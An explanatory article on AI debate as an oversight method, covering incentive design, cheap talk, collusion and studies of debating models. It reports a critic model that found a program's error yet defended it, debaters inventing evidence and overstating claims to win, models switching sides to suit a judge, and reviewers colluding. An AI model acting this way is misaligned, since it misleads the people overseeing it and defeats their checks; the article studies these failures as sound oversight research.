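# Giving AI agents opposing objectives: collusion, performative argument and judge exploitation

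## What it means to give AI agents opposing objectives

Adversarial framing means giving AI agents opposing roles or rewards, so that each has a reason to find fault with the other. Designers use it when the person who needs an answer cannot easily check it, as with a long program or a proof in an unfamiliar field. Usually, two agents argue, and a judge, either a person or another model, reads the exchange and gives a verdict. Designers hope that an opponent will expose errors the judge alone would have missed.

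*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports exchanges of this kind on competitive-programming problems. One problem gives two numbers, n and s, and asks for a tree (a diagram that branches out from a single root) with n points whose subtree sizes add up to s. The size of a point's subtree is the number of points at or below that point. If no such tree exists, the program must print "No". The total is smallest when every other point hangs directly from the root. The root's subtree then has size n and the other n − 1 subtrees each have size 1, so the total is 2n − 1. A large language model, Qwen3.5-122B, wrote a program that rejected totals below n but accepted the impossible totals from n to 2n − 2. Given n = 3 and s = 3, the program printed "Yes" and a tree whose total is 5.

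A second copy of the same model served as critic and had to commit to "agree" or "disagree" before the discussion began. It traced five inputs by hand, judged the program correct on all of them, and agreed. Then, in its reasoning before its first speech, it found the correct minimum and concluded that the program would give a wrong answer. It then recalled being instructed to represent its position as correct, and it defended the program in both of its speeches. The judge, the smaller Qwen3.5-35B, was instructed to trace the code itself. It tried n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the total was wrong, and ruled against both the author and the critic.

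The judge was right to reject the program, which failed six of ten hidden tests. The same judge had accepted it without seeing any discussion. Elasky and colleagues credit the critic with supplying the lower bound in their summary of the case, but the critic's speeches in the full transcript never state it. The critic was assigned to find the fault and did find it, but argued the opposite.

### The 2018 proposal

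The idea of having AI systems argue before a judge goes back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed it as a way to train systems on questions too hard for a human to judge directly. In the proposed game, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human reads the whole exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. A model learns the game by self-play, playing against copies of itself and receiving reward when it wins.

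If one agent wins with probability p, the other wins with probability 1 − p. The two probabilities always add up to 1, so any gain for one agent is an equal loss for the other, and the game is constant-sum. Irving and colleagues use the more common term "zero-sum". *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) formally states the condition as u₂ = −u₁, where u₁ and u₂ are the two agents' payoffs. Subtracting one half from each win probability gives payoffs of this form without changing how either agent should play. The paper treats the judge as part of the game's rules, not as a player. The judge receives no payoff, and the agents adapt to whatever the judge rewards.

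Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on holiday. One agent, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one agent has no reply that could change the judge's mind. A full answer would need every consideration for and against every destination, with the replies to each, which is far too much to read. The debate covers only one sequence of these arguments, but if both agents always choose their strongest reply, its outcome is evidence about the arguments left out.

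How much this could gain in principle is a question for complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources they need. Replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. A judge who only checks a proposed answer x can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts", the class called NP. Add an opponent, and x must survive every possible reply y:

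∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

Each additional round adds another quantifier. With a polynomial number of rounds and perfect play, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a dispute over a count it couldn't do itself. Alice states how many primes lie below some huge number and how many lie below half of it. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is also false, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, and Bob again says which part is wrong, until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test that number for primality.

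The theorem assumes perfect players, and Irving and colleagues treat it as an analogy. The practical case rests on their premise that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a story consistent with everything the opponent can bring up, while the opponent only has to find one flaw. If the premise holds, they hope that both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can in the game's equilibria (pairs of strategies where neither agent can do better by changing only its own), and that training will find such equilibria.

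"AI safety via debate" tested opposing agents on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from six bright pixels chosen at random. Two players, one honest and one lying, each named a digit and then took turns choosing the pixels to reveal. The judge sided with the honest player on 88.9% of images, but only 74.4% when the liar did not have to name a digit in advance. The players were search programs that could query the judge freely, which brings the test close to perfect play. Neither player could misreport a pixel, so the liar could support a false answer only by choosing which true pixels to reveal. The experiment therefore did not test false statements in ordinary language.

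*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) left open whether the premise holds for statements that are hard to fact-check, and whether people can judge debaters who are more skilled than they are at persuasion and deception. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) pointed out that the original framework allows the honest agent an exponential number of simulation steps, so a refutation can exist but take too much computation to find. They designed protocols in which the honest agent needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest agent can use exponentially many.

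In practice, the results are mixed. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five model pairings they tried. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debate helped human judges but not weaker AI judges.

### What each arrangement pays for

In the 2018 game the agents choose what to argue, and both may give the same answer. Many later experiments instead use competitive debate, in which each agent is assigned an answer and wins if the judge adopts it. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) defines the payoff as the probability that the judge's verdict matches the agent's assigned answer. With two possible answers the game stays constant-sum, but whenever one answer is right, the agent assigned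 the other is rewarded for getting the judge to accept a falsehood.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one agent argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) assigned their consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy, where the consultant argues for the answer it worked out itself.

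In an author-critic setup, one agent produces something and the other assesses it. In the tree case, the author won if the judge found the program correct, and the critic won if the judge found its assessment correct. Both could win or both could lose, so the game was not constant-sum. Under these rules, a critic gains nothing by objecting to a program that the judge will accept. But once the critic has committed to "agree", both agents win only if the judge accepts the program, so both are rewarded when a bad program gets past the judge. Rewarding the critic whenever the judge rejects the work would restore the conflict, but it would also give the critic a reason to object to everything.

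When agents review each other's work, rewarding a reviewer for each fault that an outside test confirms gives it a reason to search for faults. Rewarding it for finishing the review or agreeing with the other reviewers gives it no such reason, whatever its role is called. If two agents grade each other, they can also trade lenient grades.

The word "debate" also covers a practice with little opposition. In consensus-seeking debate, several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise towards agreement, often without a judge. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) notes that this is also called "multi-agent deliberation". It aims to produce a better answer rather than to supervise a stronger system. According to Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, researchers reported in 2023 that copies of a model were more often accurate when they debated to reach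 a shared answer. Chen and colleagues model these agents as sharing one payoff, the probability that their answers match, regardless of whether the answers are true.

Chen and colleagues propose collaborative debate as an alternative. The agents start from different views, but each aims to give the judge true and missing information. Formally, an agent's payoff is

I(Y; m | X₀, M)

where Y is the right answer, m is the agent's message, X₀ is what the judge knew at the start and M is the debate so far. The expression measures how much the message reduces uncertainty about the right answer. Nobody can calculate it during a debate on an open question, so the agents receive it as an instruction to supply missing evidence and concede correct points. Which of these incentives a designer should choose is a separate matter from what they are.

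### Opposition by instruction and opposition by reward

A designer can create opposition in a prompt or in training. Rahman and colleagues used a prompt to tell two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which side to take. The prompt in the tree case also mentioned winning and losing, but the verdict did not change either model. By contrast, the debaters in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) were rewarded for winning during training. They debated questions about short stories that they could read and the judge could not. One defended the correct answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one.

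Results about prompted agents need not hold for trained ones. A prompted debater argues the way its earlier training taught it to argue when assigned a side. Training a debater to win strengthens whatever it did before a win, which may be choosing a good quotation, finding a real flaw in the opponent's case, or using a confident tone if the judge responds to tone. A test with prompted agents can therefore miss both the tricks and the skill at refutation that training would develop. It also doesn't fully test the 2018 premise, because that premise concerns agents near the best possible play. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttal speeches made no measurable difference to verdicts, but they leave open whether the same speeches would be useful in training.

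### How the opposition fails

Agents meant to differ may converge on a shared answer, and the judge then loses the disagreement that the design was supposed to supply. Chen and colleagues saw this in consensus-seeking debates between a strong model and a weaker one, where the strong model gave up correct judgments to reach agreement. Disagreement could have been useful to a judge. Across their pairs of models, a perfect arbiter who took the right answer whenever either model had it would have removed 18% to 77% of the better model's errors.

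Performative argument fills a role or pleases the judge without reflecting what the agent would conclude on its own. The critic's speeches in the tree case are an example. Judge exploitation means winning through a weakness of the judge rather than through evidence. In the digit experiment, successful lies clustered on 8 and 9 because players could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest player could not show the dark gaps that rule out an 8. A judge reading text may favor long or confident arguments. The two failures often occur together, as when a debater on the wrong side wins by sounding sure, but an agent can also exploit a judge to win with an answer it would have reached anyway.

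Collusion is coordination between agents meant to oppose or check each other, in a way that harms the person relying on them. It can be explicit, when agents arrange it through messages, or tacit, when each agent learns that leniency earns more reward. Irving and colleagues give an example of a well-meant change that encourages it. If the designer rewards both agents when both seem honest, the game is no longer constant-sum, and both agents can gain by telling lies that agree. In a true constant-sum game, the agents cannot increase their combined reward, though Irving and colleagues add that a capable enough agent might tamper with the system so that both sides win.

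Convergence is the hardest of these to interpret, because it is sometimes what the designer wanted. Suppose a reviewer calls a function unsafe, reads the author's defence, and withdraws the objection, writing "that settles my concern". This may be honest persuasion by a sound defence, in which case the system has worked. It may be conformity, where the reviewer changed its answer merely because the author held a different one. Or it may be collusion, where the reviewer has learned that withdrawing objections gets its own work through review more easily. The transcript can be identical in all three cases. Asking the reviewer for its reasons does not settle which one occurred, since an agent that gave way for some other cause can still write a plausible justification afterwards. Two copies of one model may also agree without influencing each other, because they made the same mistake before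 the exchange began.

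## Deciding whether agents should compete, seek agreement or collaborate

Before choosing models or writing prompts, a designer has to decide whether to reward each agent for winning the verdict, reaching agreement or informing the judge. Chen and colleagues compared the three in theory and in tests, and ranked collaboration first and competition last. Economists who studied courts and government ministries had earlier found good reasons to prefer competition. Whether the judge can check what the agents tell it explains most of the disagreement.

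### When talk is cheap

Cheap talk is communication that requires no sacrifice from the speaker and that the listener cannot check. A debater's claim that "this program handles every input" is cheap talk if the judge cannot run or trace the program, because the debater can write it as easily when the program is broken as when it works.

Suppose Alice must defend the answer "the program is correct" and Bob the answer "the program has an error". Alice wins if the judge accepts the program, whether or not it works, so she makes the speech most likely to persuade the judge, and that speech is the same in both cases. Bob reasons in the same way. A judge who understands their position learns nothing from either speech and relies on what it knew before the debate. Once the judge ignores the speeches, neither debater can gain by changing theirs, and the judge has no reason to start listening.

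Economists call this a babbling equilibrium. The speeches have no statistical connection to the right answer, though they may be fluent and detailed. Chen and colleagues take the idea from Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model of cheap talk and use it to explain why competitive debate often disappoints.

### What a judge can learn from two messages

Chen and colleagues model the judge as an ideal reasoner who updates on evidence by Bayes' rule. Before the debate, the judge has a prior probability that the work is correct and has read both agents' initial answers and reasoning, X₀. Each message m then contributes

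ℓ(m) = log [ P(m | correct, X₀) / P(m | error, X₀) ]

The fraction measures how many times likelier the agent is to send this message if the work is correct than if it contains an error. The judge adds the contributions to the log-odds it already had:

log-odds after the debate = log-odds before + ℓ(Alice's message) + ℓ(Bob's message)

A total above zero means that the work is more likely correct than not. In a babbling equilibrium every message contributes zero.

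Suppose a judge gives a program a 60% chance of being correct after reading the initial answers. The log-odds are log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 using natural logarithms. Alice reports that the program handles several difficult inputs, which adds 0.5 to the log-odds. Bob describes an input that seems to make the program loop forever. His message is about 4.5 times more likely if the program has an error than if it is correct, so it adds −1.5. The total is −0.59, or a 36% chance that the program is correct, so the judge rejects it.

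Suppose the agents must reach agreement, and Bob drops his objection. The judge sees only Alice's message, so the total rises to 0.91 and the program appears to have a 71% chance of being correct. The judge accepts a program that it would have rejected if it had seen all the evidence. If the judge instead treats both messages as babble, its estimate stays at 60% and it also accepts.

Adding the two contributions is exact only if the messages are independent given the right answer and X₀. Debaters reply to each other, and two copies of one model tend to notice the same things, so a judge who adds their contributions can count the same observation twice.

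Chen and colleagues use this model to derive a result for each arrangement. In competitive debate, when the debaters settle into whichever equilibrium is worst for the judge, the lowest error rate the judge can achieve is the one it would have had from X₀ alone. The judge can always match that rate by ignoring the transcript, but it can't improve on it because debaters who are free to claim anything will make the transcript independent of the truth.

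They treat consensus-seeking as a filter that keeps only what both agents accept. A judge with the full transcript could apply this filter itself, so a judge who sees only the filtered part can never do better. The second judge does worse whenever the missing disagreement would have corrected its verdict, as Bob's objection would have done.

In collaborative debate, each agent's payoff is the information that its message adds. The judge can again ignore the transcript, so its error rate cannot rise. A message can reduce errors only if it could change the verdict, so Chen and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that the error rate falls whenever the messages carry any information about the right answer. For example, a judge who is 90% sure of an answer, and who will be either 85% or 95% sure after reading a message, learns something but gives the same verdict either way and makes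 just as many mistakes.

### What the ranking assumes

The definitions behind these results put competitive debate at a disadvantage, because Chen and colleagues judge it by its worst equilibrium and the other two arrangements by their best.

The difference can matter a great deal. Suppose two lamps each show red or green at random. Alice sees one, Bob sees the other, and a judge must decide whether the colors match. The judge answers "yes" if their reports match and "no" otherwise. Alice wins if the answer is "yes", and Bob wins if it is "no". If either player reports truthfully, that report is a coin toss from the other's point of view, so the other wins half the time whatever they report. Neither can gain by lying, so truthful reporting is an equilibrium, and the judge is always right. Random reporting is also an equilibrium, but the judge is then right only half the time. The definition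 for competitive debate counts the random equilibrium.

Pessimism about debate is more justified when both debaters already know the right answer and can say anything they like. They can then make the same speeches whichever answer is right. Since a constant-sum game has only one value, each debater's chance of winning is also the same in both cases, so the user learns nothing new from the verdict in any equilibrium.

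Consensus-seeking debate would have looked just as bad as competitive debate if Chen and colleagues had judged it by its worst equilibrium. A reward for agreement, like a reward for winning, does not depend on the truth. For example, two agents that always answer "correct" earn the full reward for agreeing but give the judge no information.

The analysis of collaboration assumes most of its result by giving agents a payoff for informing the judge. A designer who needs oversight usually does not know what the agents want, and telling an agent to seek the truth does not give it that goal. The payoff also does not require honesty, because mutual information measures only how closely a message tracks the answer. If an agent always names the wrong one of two answers, a judge who knows this learns as much as from an agent that always names the right one, but a judge who trusts the agent will be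 wrong every time.

Chen and colleagues suggest that developers could train debaters on information gain instead of persuasion. This training would have to use questions with known answers, and developers would have to hope that what the debaters learn carries over to other questions.

### Tests on finding errors

Chen and colleagues tested the arrangements on RealMistake, a benchmark of language-model responses in which people have marked the errors. The main test used 420 GPT-4 responses, split equally among three tasks: writing a maths problem to given requirements, checking claims against evidence, and deciding whether a question is answerable. Two models debated whether each response contained an error. A judge running on the same model as the first debater gave the verdict in competitive and collaborative debate.

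The main measure is the F2 score. With precision P (the share of flagged responses that really contain an error) and recall R (the share of flawed responses that the judge flags),

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

F2 weights recall more than precision, on the view that a missed error is worse than a false alarm. The table shows the average F2 score, from 0 to 100, across the three tasks.

| First debater | Second debater | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
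|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 70B | 82.2 | 56.4 | 85.0 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o mini | 82.2 | 80.2 | 85.5 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | Mistral Small | 82.2 | 34.0 | 75.0 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral Small | 81.7 | 63.6 | 78.6 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-R1 | 82.2 | 24.9 | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | 81.7 | 57.0 | 81.6 | 84.7 |

Competitive debate scored below the better single model in all six pairings, by roughly 2 to 57 points. When Chen and colleagues repeated four of the pairings ten times with more random sampling, the average gap ranged from about 10 to 38 points.

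The babbling argument predicts that an ideal judge gains nothing from the debate. It does not predict these losses, because an ideal judge would never do worse than it did with the initial answers. A real judge does worse when it treats empty speeches as evidence. Chen and colleagues call the debaters' part in this "debate hacking" and describe three forms of it. Debaters invented evidence or misread the task's requirements, made claims with more confidence than the evidence allowed, and raised side issues irrelevant to the answer. All three forms are performative argument, and they become judge exploitation when they win the debate. In one debate over a maths problem, a debater claimed that "including the cost of the scooter is unnecessary", which Chen and colleagues mark as a misreading.

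An independent rater's assessment of the transcripts supports the same conclusion. On responses where the two models initially disagreed, the rater found the largest share of contradicted claims in competitive debates and the largest share of supported claims in collaborative ones. Longer competitive debates also gave worse results, while length made little difference in collaborative debates.

The size of collaboration's lead needs more caution, because F2 favors judges that flag many responses. About 62% of the GPT-4 responses contain an error, so a detector that flagged every response would score about 89, higher than any entry in the table. A higher F2 may therefore reflect better judgment or only more flagging.

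Precision and recall for GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1 on the answerability task can be calculated from the published F2 and F1 scores (F1 weights the two equally). Of the 140 responses, 87 contained an error. After competitive debate, the judge flagged only 20 responses, 10 of them correctly, whereas random flags would have been right 62% of the time. After collaborative debate, it flagged 91, 63 of them correctly. Competition did harm in this case. Collaboration avoided that harm, but the judge's verdicts were right on 88 responses, only one more than if it had flagged everything.

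Collaboration also had a much smaller advantage over consensus-seeking than over competition. In the ten repeated runs, it beat consensus-seeking by about 0.6 to 2.6 points. With models of similar ability, collaborative debate beat the better single model by a little over 2 points. GPT-4o mini did better alone than in debate with the weaker Mistral Small or with a copy of itself. The result with the copy suggests that collaboration helps mainly by combining different models' knowledge.

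Two features of the collaborative protocol complicate the comparison. First, it holds a debate only when the initial answers differ, whereas the competitive protocol debates every response. Chen and colleagues checked the effect of this difference by adding the same rule to competitive debate, which improved its scores, but they stayed below those of collaborative debate on every pairing. Second, the collaborative prompt still assigns each agent an answer to defend, while telling it to look for decisive errors on both sides, adopt the opponent's valid points and admit one way in which its own case might fail. The experiment therefore favors instructing opposed agents to concede rather than to win, but it does not favor removing the opposition.

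The agents also received their aims as instructions, so the tests compare ways of prompting and leave the incentives in the theory largely untested. Most of the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may respond differently to the same prompts.

### The economic case for competition

Much of the economics of advice concerns speakers who can hide evidence but cannot forge it. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) studied when competition between such speakers reveals all the relevant information.

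They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is sophisticated and knows what information exists and what the speaker wants. For example, suppose a seller can show or hide a program's test score, which ranges from 1 to 10. A seller with a 10 shows it. The buyer then takes silence to mean 9 or less, so a seller with a 9 shows it too. The same reasoning continues down the scale until the buyer assumes the worst about silence, so even a single self-interested seller reveals the score.

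A buyer who takes statements at face value and draws no conclusion from silence lacks this protection. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition does not generally protect such a buyer, but can if the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, full disclosure requires that at least one speaker wants the truth known, whatever it is.

Competitive debate over two answers is designed so that, whichever answer is right, one debater wins if the judge finds out. But that debater also needs evidence that the judge can verify. If a debater, Bob, names an input and the judge runs the program and sees it fail, Bob's message is no longer cheap talk, because a correct program has no such input. Chen and colleagues assume that no message can move the judge's log-odds by more than a fixed amount, but that limit does not apply to a confirmed counterexample.

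Errors are often easier to prove than correctness. One failing input proves that a program is wrong, but no single input proves that it is right, so Alice may have no conclusive evidence even when she correctly argues that the program works. The judge then has to estimate whether Bob would have found an error if there were one, which takes some of the sophistication that competition was supposed to replace. Bob's failure to find an error is evidence for Alice if he searched thoroughly, but it means little if he barely searched.

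In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, Ravindran and Cui (2020) studied speakers who persuade by choosing which tests to run. In models of this kind, the speaker commits to a test before seeing the result and cannot misreport it. With only two possible truths and speakers whose interests are directly opposed, the listener learns the truth in every equilibrium, provided that at least one speaker cares what the listener believes. Cheap talk between equally opposed speakers can leave the listener with no information, because speakers can make unsupported claims.

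Adding speakers does not always help the listener, even when evidence is verifiable. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) showed in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when speakers lose something by disclosing evidence, each may disclose less because others are present, and the listener can be worse off. A tight word limit could impose such a loss on AI debaters, since every piece of evidence takes up room that an agent could use for something else.

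### Paying agents to search

In the cases so far, the agents already had their evidence. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a reason to use opposed agents when someone must first look for evidence. In its model, the decision-maker cannot observe how hard an agent searched and can base rewards only on the final decision. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) presents a version simple enough to work through.

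A manager expands a project if only evidence for expansion turns up, cuts it if only evidence for cuts turns up, and leaves it alone if both kinds or neither turn up. Searching for either kind takes an agent effort K. Suppose each search succeeds half the time.

If a single agent is responsible for searching both sides and is rewarded when the project changes, it has a 50% chance of being paid whether it searches one side or both, because a search of both sides finds evidence on exactly one side half the time. The second search costs K without raising the chance of a reward. Once the agent has found evidence for expansion, it has no reason to look for evidence against it, because finding any would lose it the reward. Paying the agent when the project stays as it is doesn't help, because an agent that never searched would be paid every time.

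With two agents, the manager can pay one only for expansion and the other only for cuts. Each wins when it finds evidence and its rival does not, which happens a quarter of the time. A reward of 4K covers the cost of searching, and an agent that does not search earns nothing, so both agents search, one for each side of the question.

The same problem arises when one AI reviewer has to find both the strengths and the weaknesses of a piece of work and its reward depends only on the verdict. The argument applies to agents that are trained with this kind of reward and that need some effort to search thoroughly. It applies only weakly to two prompted agents that receive no reward.

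Beniers and colleagues add that the order of search matters. When both agents search at once over a longer period and one finds evidence early, the other can no longer win and has a reason to stop. The manager then has to reward that agent for bringing the decision back to the status quo, which also rewards agents who did nothing. If the agents search in turn, the manager can set the second agent's reward after seeing what the first one found. A manager could reward a critic this way if the critic reads the author's evidence before starting work. Searching in turn makes the decision slower or the search less complete.

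### Competition without a constant sum

Competing agents can also have goals besides winning. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) consider a user who consults several AI systems, none of which fully shares the user's goals. For example, a doctor might consult models backed by different drug companies. Each model's objective favors better treatment but also its own company's drug. If every relevant company has a model, the biases can cancel, so the average of the models' objectives equals the doctor's.

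Under this condition, they prove that the doctor can do as well as with a single perfectly aligned model. In equilibrium, no model gains by switching to the way a perfectly aligned model would talk. The doctor's payoff is an average of the models' payoffs, so the doctor wouldn't gain from the switch either, and must already be doing as well as with an aligned model. If the average matches the doctor's goals only to within an error ε, the doctor loses at most 2ε. The proof requires the switch to have the same effect whichever model makes it, which holds if an aligned model could teach the doctor the best action. The models must also commit to their behavior in advance, and the doctor must know that behavior and respond optimally.

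The guarantee does not cover a debate in which each side's only goal is to win. One debater's goal is the verdict "correct" and the other's is the verdict "error", whatever the truth is, so no average of the two goals amounts to seeking the right verdict. The drug models meet the condition because each one's goal gives some weight to good treatment. The guarantee also does not hold if all the models share a bias, as they might if one company trained them all.

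### Matching the arrangement to the conditions

Competition is the better choice when the judge can check the claims that would settle the question and the agents need an incentive to find them. It suits code with runnable tests and factual disputes over documents the judge can open. It is a poor choice when the judge has only the agents' arguments to go on, and a worse one when the judge is swayed by confident language. Protocols that make more claims checkable therefore make competition suitable for more questions.

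Consensus-seeking suits agents that the designer has reason to think are honest, and that are similar in ability but make different mistakes. Collina and colleagues note that formal work on how agents reach agreement assumes they state their true beliefs. In the RealMistake tests, consensus-seeking debate beat both single models when GPT-4o mini was paired with Llama, but did worse than the better model in the other four pairings. Because agents in these debates can concede for reasons unrelated to the evidence, a designer should save each agent's initial answer and any objection it later withdraws, so that the judge can still use the disagreement.

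Collaboration makes most sense when agents hold different information, the judge cannot verify much, and the designer has no particular reason to fear that the agents want to mislead the judge. Teams that prompt different companies' models to act as reviewers are often in this position. If the agents might deceive their overseer, instructing them to be helpful offers no protection, because two agents with a shared interest in hiding a fact can appear to comply while both leaving it out.

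A designer can also keep the agents on opposing sides but change what they are rewarded for. In a code review, one agent would look for failures and another would defend the program. Each would earn credit for claims that a test confirms and lose credit for claims that a test refutes, and neither would be rewarded for the verdict itself. The agent looking for failures could then concede that a program works without giving up a reward, and would still have a reason to search for an input that breaks it. Claims that the tests can't check would still be cheap talk, and the designer would have to decide how far to trust the agents on them.

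## Assigning positions: when agents argue for what they do not believe

A designer who sets agents against each other can assign each agent a position to defend or let it choose its own.

Assigning positions gives the judge a case for each answer even when both agents would have given the same one. One agent then has to argue against its own conclusion, but it can still be defending the correct answer. This happens when two copies of a model both reach the wrong answer and one is assigned to argue for the right one.

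Agents that choose their positions can argue for what they concluded, but if they choose the same one, the judge has nothing to compare. An agent rewarded for winning also has a reason to pick the side the judge will like, even if it concluded otherwise. Performative argument can therefore occur whether positions are chosen or assigned. Some designers compromise by letting one agent choose and assigning the remaining position to the other.

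Debaters sometimes abandon an assigned side by admitting or hinting that their answer is wrong. GPT-4 did this by default when asked to defend wrong answers to algebra questions, even when instructed to hold its position. Researchers try to prevent such admissions because they let the judge decide just by noticing them. One method is to ask the model what mistake could lead to the wrong answer, then ask it to write a solution containing that mistake in the style of a confident student. But an admission is useful to someone who wants the right answer. A rule against conceding removes it and leaves speeches like those in the tree case, in which the critic defended a program it had already found to be wrong.

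### What counts as a model's belief

A test for performative argument needs only an answer that the model gives when nobody has assigned it a side, and that stays the same when someone repeats or rewords the question. The test does not depend on whether language models have beliefs in the human sense, which is disputed.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, built a debate experiment on this definition. They collected 300 questions without agreed answers. Most were moral choices, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time and needs to pass. Others were matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They put each question five times to four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash), told them not to stay neutral, and took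 each model's most common answer as its stance. Then they reworded the questions and discarded every question on which any model's stance changed, which left 145.

They also measured how much the answers varied when they repeated a question six times, using the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers of type i (the first stance, the second stance or a refusal). Entropy is 0 when all six answers agree and about 1.10 when they are spread evenly over the three types. A single stray answer in six gives 0.45. The models' averages lay between 0.011 and 0.021, which implies that no model gave stray answers on more than five of the 145 questions.

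These stances are firm, but a firm stance could be a reply the model learned in training and repeats regardless of what its other reasoning would support. The instruction to take a side may also have led the models to take stances they would not otherwise have taken. Carro and colleagues call their method "relatively weak". It also removes the questions on which models waver, so the results reveal little about those questions, even though users may most want a debate on them.

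### Choosing the judge's side

Before each sequential debate, in which the agents speak in turn, Carro and colleagues gave one model a description of the judge, written to clash with the model's stance, and then asked which side it preferred to defend. For instance, when a model had put duty above retribution, they described the judge as vindictive and inclined toward vigilante justice.

When the models were given a description of the judge, they frequently switched to the side that judge would favor, but without one they rarely left their own stance. The difference on matched questions was statistically significant in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001), although a p-value does not measure how large the shift was. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, where they had no opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

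The prompt told the models that their goal was to convince the judge and win, and choosing the easier side serves that goal. Switching sides therefore does not show that they had changed their minds or were disobeying anyone, but it does mean that a designer cannot infer an agent's opinion from the side it picks. A designer who wants agents to argue for their own conclusions should ask for those conclusions before mentioning a contest, and should tell the agents nothing about what the judge prefers.

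The judge's description appeared only in the debaters' instructions. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was given no personality and was told to be objective, so a model that switched sides was adapting to a fictional judge.

### The advantage of speaking second

Carro and colleagues ran debates in two formats, giving each debater three turns of about 200 words. In simultaneous debates, both agents write at once and see only the earlier rounds. In sequential debates, the second speaker also sees what the first has just written, so it can attack one more argument than its opponent can, and its last speech goes unanswered.

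Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates, so a second speaker with no advantage would win about 145. The second speaker won significantly more than that in five of the six pairings, all except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Chance alone would produce 162 or more wins less than 3% of the time, so a significant result here means the second speaker won at least about 56% of the debates.

Having the last word may not fully explain the second speaker's advantage. The opening model had also chosen its side, often to suit the fictional judge, and the second speaker received the other side. If the real judge tended to share the models' original stances, the second speaker often had the side the judge already preferred. Carro and colleagues reran each debate with the other model choosing and opening, which controls for differences in skill. But when both models chose the same side, the opener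 defended that side both times, so the rerun did not separate the effect of speaking order from that of the side.

Simultaneous speeches avoid the problem and let the designer show the judge the same two arguments in either order, which is impossible when one replies to the other. If agents have to speak in turn, the designer can hold four debates on each question, one for each combination of side assignment and speaking order.

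### Persuasive arguments and well-rated arguments

To compare how persuasive the debaters were, Carro and colleagues used Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

In simultaneous debates, o3 was rated 110.7 and Gemini 2.0 Flash −88.3, which gives o3 a 76% chance of beating Gemini. Carro and colleagues then treated each model as two players, one arguing for the model's own stance and one arguing against it, and recalculated the ratings.

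All four models were more persuasive when they argued for their own stance, though the size of the difference varied with the model and the format. In sequential debates, Claude Sonnet 4 had an overall rating of 6.0 and o3 had 107.6, which gives Claude a 36% chance of beating o3. But their ratings were almost identical when each model argued for its own stance. Consultants also won more often when arguing for their own stance, whether or not they had chosen the side.

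Carro and colleagues take this as support for the 2018 premise that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The support is limited because the questions had no right answers. At most, the result shows that a model has an advantage when it argues for what it believes, which helps the truth only when the belief is correct.

A simpler explanation is that the judge favored stances it already held. In simultaneous debates, the judge gave 24 verdicts on each question, with different debaters on each side, and on average 84.5% of them favored the same stance. Random verdicts would average about 58%. One side may have had better arguments, but Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part. The four debaters seem to have shared many stances. For example, they consistently put obeying the law above keeping a promise. If the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared those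 stances too, a debater arguing for its own belief was usually arguing for the judge's as well. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need the judge's answer before the debate and enough questions on which judge and debater disagree.

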